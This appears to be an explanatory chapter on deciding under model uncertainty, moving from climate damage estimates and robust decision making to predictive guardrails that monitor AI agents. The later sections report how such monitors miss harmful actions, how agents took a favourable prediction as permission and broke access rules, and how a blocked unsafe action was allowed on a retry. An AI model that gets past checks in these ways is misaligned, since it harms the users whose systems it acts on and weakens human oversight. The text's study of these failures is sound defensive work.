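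The argument is convincing for damage at 6 °C, but "nothing" is too strong for a power grid. If records show how often a plant fails on cold nights, drawing those failures at random is a good way to estimate how often several plants fail together, though it can't supply a missing equation.

Pindyck also claims that the choice of model hardly matters once people agree on a discount rate. The estimates from DICE and PAGE fit this claim, differing by only $2 at a 3 percent rate, but FUND's estimate was a fifth of theirs. Changing the model could therefore matter about as much as changing the rate from 5 to 3 percent.

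### What happens when nobody calculates

One reply to Pindyck is that people can find and correct the faults in an explicit model because its formulas are written down. The working group's 2013 update described several such corrections. In some runs of the older version of FUND, the savings on heating could grow without limit as the world warmed. Its formula for farm damage divided one random number by another, which could give absurd results when the second was close to zero.

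Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, compare five alternatives, including expert judgement, and conclude that integrated assessment models are the best tool available. They want the government to keep revising its estimates of the social cost of carbon.

Another reply is that a decision still implies a number even if no one calculates it. Clark, like Pindyck, warns in the memo that the dollar figures mislead people. But when the EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plant emissions, it put no dollar value on the climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. As in the fuel economy case that went to court, leaving out the value treats the harm as exactly zero, a more precise figure than any of the estimates Clark rejected.

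Different assumptions can turn an estimated gain into a loss. The EPA estimated that the February 2026 repeal of vehicle emission standards would bring a gain of up to $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* included climate damage, estimated fuel savings differently, and found a loss of at least $700 billion from the repeal for cars and other light vehicles alone. It's not clear how much of the reversal comes from including climate damage, because the EPA had counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings.

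Pindyck doesn't propose leaving the harm out either. In one of his examples, experts give a 20 percent chance that output falls by 10 percent in 50 years, a 10 percent chance that it falls by 30 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it falls by half. The expected loss is

$$0.20 \times 10\% + 0.10 \times 30\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 7.5\%.$$

Discounting this loss and dividing it by the emission cuts needed to prevent it gives a social cost of carbon. Pindyck agrees that this is also a model. Its probabilities are no better grounded than those in a Monte Carlo simulation, and the answer still depends on the discount rate. Its advantage is that anyone can see and replace the guesses. A grid operator can keep the detailed simulator and put its most important guesses on the first page of the report.

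### What a report on an AI's plan should show

Suppose an AI proposes a lean schedule for the frost week and reports "0.03 hours of lost supply expected". The limit is 0.1 hours, so the schedule seems to pass easily. The figure comes from 3,000 rollouts, 45 of which had a two-hour power cut:

$$\frac{45 \times 2}{3{,}000} = 0.03 \text{ hours}.$$

A statistician might add a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.04 hours. This interval includes only the uncertainty from running a limited number of rollouts, not the error from anything the simulator leaves out.

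The report should separate facts from value choices. How often a plant fails is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain. The limit of 0.1 hours and the rule that every lost hour counts the same are value choices. Frank (2017) argues in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that scientists who advise governments have a duty to state their uncertainties honestly and to consider the consequences of different kinds of error. An engineer who chooses a discount factor or a damage formula for the operator has a similar duty to disclose that choice.

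The most useful part of a *sensitivity analysis*, which varies the assumptions to see how the result changes, is usually the point at which the verdict reverses. Suppose a share $q$ of the two-hour cuts stops enough gas production to turn them into 40-hour blackouts. The expected loss is then

$$0.015 \times \big(2(1-q) + 40q\big) = 0.03 + 0.57q.$$

It passes 0.1 hours when $q$ is about 0.12, or roughly one cut in eight. Engineers may be unable to estimate $q$, but they can discuss whether one in eight is plausible. This is easier to judge than a table of results for forty assumptions.

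A single headline figure can hide the possibility that a plan's costs exceed its savings. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) reports that the administration's own analyses of the vehicle repeal put its costs at anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. The top of that range exceeds the announced saving of $1.3 trillion.

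The report should also give separate results from models with different structures because averaging them, as with the $21, hides the disagreement that the reader most needs to know about. For example, a model learned from past winters might predict 0.05 hours, while one in which a fifth of the cuts lead to a 40-hour blackout might predict 0.14. Their average with the first model is about 0.07, which would pass.

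All three models may leave out the same factor, so the report also has to include the conditions under which they stop applying, such as a still night at −14 °C.

### A plan that is good enough in every model

The operator now has several predictions but no agreed probabilities for them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for such cases. It is a method for finding a plan that does acceptably under many models, rather than the plan that is best under one.

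Analysts run each candidate plan under many combinations of assumptions. They then look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, describe those conditions in terms the decision maker can understand, and try to change the plan so that it fails less often. They usually compare plans by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result in a model and the best result any candidate achieves in that model.

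Suppose there are two alternatives to the lean schedule. One adds a reserve of oil-fired plants with their own fuel, and the other uses very little gas. The table shows each schedule's extra running cost plus its expected cost of lost supply, counting each hour of lost supply as €10 million.

| Schedule | Gas supply fixed | Past winters | Cuts reduce gas supply | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
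| Lean | €300,000 | €500,000 | €1,440,000 | €740,000 |
| Oil reserve | €400,000 | €550,000 | €800,000 | €100,000 |
| Low gas | €700,000 | €700,000 | €700,000 | €400,000 |

The oil reserve schedule costs more than the cheapest schedule in all three models, but never by more than €100,000. If it also stays within the 0.1-hour limit in all three, it is a good choice for an operator who doesn't know which model to believe.

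Probabilities can be considered at the end. If the only alternative to the third model is the one with a fixed gas supply, the lean schedule has a lower expected cost than the oil reserve only when the third model's chance of being right is below about 14 percent. As with the larger reserve, the operator only has to judge whether the chance is below that figure.

The result depends on which models are on the list. If someone added a model in which every power cut causes a 40-hour blackout, its huge losses would dominate the regrets. Leaving it out requires judging it implausible, so the method doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. The result also depends on the scoring formula. With the steeper formula for long blackouts described earlier, the lean schedule would cost about €11 million in the third model, and the low-gas schedule might then beat the oil reserve. The operator should therefore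 vary the scoring formula as well as the models.

### The grid report, rewritten

Instead of "0.03 hours of lost supply expected", the report on the lean schedule could say:

> This schedule meets the limit of 0.1 hours of lost supply in two of our three models and fails in the third. We expect 0.03 hours if power cuts don't affect the gas supply, 0.05 hours based on past winters, and 0.14 hours if one cut in five reduces the gas supply and so leads to a 40-hour blackout. The schedule fails if that share is above about one in eight, and we have no measurements of it. Plant failure rates come from our records. Management chose the limit and the rule that every lost hour counts the same. We have not shown that the risk of a cut longer than twelve hours is below 1 in 10,000. These results do not apply to windless nights below −10 °C or to anything after Sunday. The AI planned this schedule using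 the first model, and two earlier drafts failed the check. A schedule with an oil-fired reserve costs €200,000 more to run and meets the 0.1-hour limit in all three models.

The original 0.03 is still there, along with the assumption it depends on. A manager who reads only the first sentence will at least know that the models disagree about whether the schedule is acceptable.

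## Letting the prediction block or allow an action

An AI agent working on a computer may act every few seconds, too often for a person to review a prediction about each action. Developers have therefore begun to use *predictive guardrails*, programs that predict the effects of an agent's next action and can warn against it or block it. A predictive guardrail has a similar role to the gatekeeper ARIA planned, but it provides no proof, and its world model is usually a language model that describes in words what would happen.

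### From a proposed action to a verdict

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent has to get a Python project running and proposes changing the computer's own version of Python. Other programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage from changing it can mean reinstalling the operating system. A check that considers only the present screen would probably allow the change, because it solves the immediate problem.

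Before the task starts, a language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules, including a general rule that actions must serve the user's task. SafePred then works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second language model, the world model, receives the action, a description of the screen, the task, the rules, the current plan and up to seven earlier steps.
3. It predicts what will change on the screen, and whether the action could later block the task or be hard to undo.
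4. It lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within the limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation and suggestions, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The long-term prediction is a single description, so it avoids the errors that build up in a step-by-step rollout but leaves no intermediate steps to check.

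Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two sets of tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table includes HarmonyGuard, an existing guardrail that judges only the current situation.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
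| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These gains are large, and the agent also finished more tasks, which is encouraging. But SafePred used almost twice as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long. The test conditions were also fairly favorable, because the rules came from the papers that introduced the two sets of tasks.

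The main reason to predict consequences is to catch delayed harm, but there is little evidence that this works. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks. SafePred raised the number of these in which the agent followed the rules from 41 to 44, and the number it completed from 10 to 11. The 11 is inferred from the paper's other figures, because the 35 percent completion rate it gives for these tasks is actually the rate for all 100. Most of SafePred's measured benefit came from guarding against immediate risks, such as hostile instructions planted on a web page.

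Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *JANUS* that looking ahead helps. They trained a model to summarize where a task is heading and then judge whether it is safe. With this model, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded 7.1 percent of the time across four sets of tests, compared with an average of 23 percent for six other defences. On the tests of long-term planning, removing the forecasting raised the rate from 7.5 to 21.1 percent.

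In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a similar check for agents that operate phones. Tested on recorded runs, it caught 81 of 102 unsafe runs but also flagged 41 of 102 safe ones. The training data may be partly responsible for the false alarms. In one of their examples, clicking the checkout button counts as unsafe even though the user asked the agent to buy a T-shirt.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

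Chen and colleagues also had SafePred label recorded actions as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6 percent of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5 percent of the safe actions. They don't report its *recall*, the share of unsafe actions it caught, but the other figures put a limit on it. False alarms were at most 4.5 percent of all actions, and SafePred mislabeled 9.4 percent, so at least 4.9 percent were unsafe actions that it labeled safe. These made up more than half of its mistakes.

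Accuracy becomes even less informative when harm is rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail flags 60 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Guardrail | Gate that approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 6 | 0 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless actions stopped | about 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | about 95% | 99% |

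The gate that approves everything has higher accuracy, although it prevents no harm. The guardrail prevents six harmful actions, but its *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct, is only about one in nine. People who read these warnings may soon start ignoring them.

Precision measured on a test set can also be misleading. Two thirds of SeerGuard's warnings were right when half the runs were unsafe. If only one run in a hundred were unsafe and SeerGuard's error rates stayed the same, about one warning in fifty would be right.

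The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If a block ends the task, an agent facing a 5 percent false alarm rate would finish a task of 50 harmless actions only about 8 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The same rate may be tolerable if the agent can try another approach.

Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code uses an enforced check that can block an action but lets the agent try again. A language model judges the action's likely real-world effect without simulating it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter stopped 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, cut the false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. The dangerous actions were real cases, but there were only 52, so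 the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

People may do worse at the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Of these testers, 13.6 percent rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But their attention also faded, and they rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after fifty or more requests.

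In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. It therefore seems sensible to have people review plans and a program check routine steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Optional advice and enforced checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predictions actually improve an agent's decisions. They compared three conditions:

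- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent may ask a world model about an action and may ignore the answer.
- **Enforced prediction:** a gate checks each eligible action before it runs. If the gate blocks the action, the agent has to propose another, which the gate checks again.

The environment's own restrictions, such as access permissions, applied in all three.

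The tests used two simulated environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit consists of office tasks, such as publishing a report, with rules about which tools and data the agent may use. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, while its completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. IS-Bench consists of household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan, which the agent should switch off first. For IS-Bench, the table gives the share of tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely. Each cell lists the results without predictions, with optional predictions and with enforced predictions.

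| Agent | Office safety | Office completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

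Enforcement raised the office safety score of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but it also clearly lowered completion for two of them. Optional predictions raised the safety score for two agents and lowered it for the other two.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen without predictions three times, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. The drop in its score with optional predictions is probably real, because the score fell by 3.4 to 5.9 points with each of three world models. The household results are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6-Terra's rate fell by 5.5 points when it could ask for predictions, even though it never asked for one.

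The other agents also made limited use of the optional predictions. The four asked for at least one prediction in 25 to 47 percent of the office tasks. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20 percent. Some treated a favourable prediction as permission. In one case, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a prediction about filing it. The world model put the risk at zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

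Enforcement also used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without prediction on office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that having a language model look ahead before every action is resource-intensive.

The predictions were also often poor. Zhao and colleagues had seven world models label recorded actions, looking up to six actions ahead in the office tasks. Because most actions were harmless, a model could have low recall, missing many of the harmful ones, and still have fairly high overall accuracy. For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the current action. In their survey of world models that predict in text, Li and colleagues cite about 99 percent accuracy for single steps in simple, structured environments. But they report that for web pages, plain-language descriptions of changes lose their usefulness fastest as plans get longer.

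### A high safety score for an agent that does almost nothing

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions inside the enforced check. These are Qwen's results on the office tasks:

| Prediction | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Replaced by a trial in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

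Inverting a prediction turns a warning into an all-clear and vice versa. With inverted predictions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety, the highest score in the table, while its completion score fell to 4.7. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the inverted gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing commits few of the violations that lower the safety score.

A safety score alone can't show whether the predictions are any good, because an agent can follow the rules while completing almost nothing. With a simple safety prompt, the agent in the SafePred tests followed the rules in all 44 tasks with long-term risks but completed only one. A better measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes safely.

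Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of the predictions. The result with irrelevant explanations is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the gate kept its original verdicts. That result suggests that much of the safety gain comes from blocking actions, and that good explanations help the agent find another way to finish the task.

For the last row, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. This didn't help Qwen, but it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 with normal predictions to 82.4 and slightly increased its completion. Wrong predictions had probably been lowering Gemini's score. Even real results didn't prevent every violation, since each trial covers only one action and harm can come from several actions together.

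A gate can also block a dangerous action and then allow it on a later attempt. In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this, and the world model recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's new prediction still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the gate allowed the action. The run failed its safety check. Nothing had made pouring safer since the first attempt, so a better gate would keep a block until the condition that caused it has changed.

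All these predictors can also be deliberately misled, as Wang and colleagues warn, so good results on honest mistakes say little about attacks.

When an action can be tried in a copy of its environment, a trial is usually better than a prediction. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's command in an isolated copy of the computer and shows the approver what changed. In one test, the user had asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and Claude Code's automated check allowed it, but the trial showed that the tool also overwrote the source code. Trials added about half a second to each allowed command. But a copy of a computer doesn't include the people who will receive an email, and there is no duplicate power grid on which to test an action.

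### Carrying out the plan in stages

Approval doesn't have to cover the whole plan at once. The grid operator can approve Monday's part of the frost schedule, compare the results with the predictions, and release Tuesday's part only if they agree. Before each stage, the operator writes down what the simulator predicts for things that instruments can measure, and how large a difference will stop the plan:

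| Measurement on Monday | Prediction | Stop the plan if |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at six in the morning | 2,600 MW | it is below 2,300 MW |
| Reservoir at midnight | 80 percent full | it is below 76 percent |
| Plants that fail overnight | none or one | three or more fail |

Predicted blackouts don't belong in this table, because by the time one occurs, the comparison comes too late.

*EMPIRIC* (2026) uses the same method for robots. The planner attaches expected outcomes to each step and checks them after the robot carries out that step. For example, if a plan assumes that two blocks are glued together, the expected outcome is that they rise together. If they separate, the sequence stops by default, and the planner can revise the plan, gather more information or correct its simulator.

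Choosing how large a difference should stop the plan is harder than it looks. Suppose the operator checks the reserve every hour and stops whenever it falls outside a range that should contain 99 percent of values. Even if the simulator is perfect and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the week is

$$1 - 0.99^{168} \approx 82\%.$$

A wider range causes fewer false alarms but can miss a slow drift. If the reserve is 100 MW below its prediction every hour, each hour's difference may fall within the range even though the simulator is clearly wrong. The operator should therefore also check the average difference over the day.

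The model used for comparison has to stay fixed. If it keeps adjusting to new observations, a gradual change may never show up as a difference. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot monitor that compares events with a separately trained model whose parameters don't change while the robot works.

Monitors miss failures too. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor watched a real robot pack reels in 40 trials. It detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of them, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. That is useful for packing reels, but it would not be good enough if a missed failure could black out a region.

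Stopping also requires a safe state to stop in, and a grid can't pause. The operator therefore needs a fallback schedule for each day, checked in advance, and each stage has to leave enough fuel and water to run that schedule. Similarly, if an agent is moving a database, stopping halfway may do more damage than finishing, so the stages should end before or after the move.

### Keeping actions reversible

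A mismatch is most useful if someone can still undo what caused it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't meet the last requirement, because people may already have read it.

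Undoing an action can also cause harm. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased any work that someone else had added since. A method that merges the saved copy with the current file kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not proceed when they overlapped.

It is often uncertain whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale. When one of the researchers reviewed 150 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. Waghmare and Sufi's own system puts any action it doesn't recognize on the most restrictive level.

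Few agents can currently undo much of what they do. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works included some way of rolling back changes, and even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system. *POLAR* (2026) describes a method that works out the steps for undoing an action before anyone approves it, so a reviewer can inspect them along with the action.

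*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. This is also a reason to put the reversible steps of a staged plan first. On Monday, the operator can turn down a plant that restarts quickly and see whether the simulator predicts the reserve correctly. Drawing down the reservoir can wait until Wednesday, because it can't be refilled during a frost.
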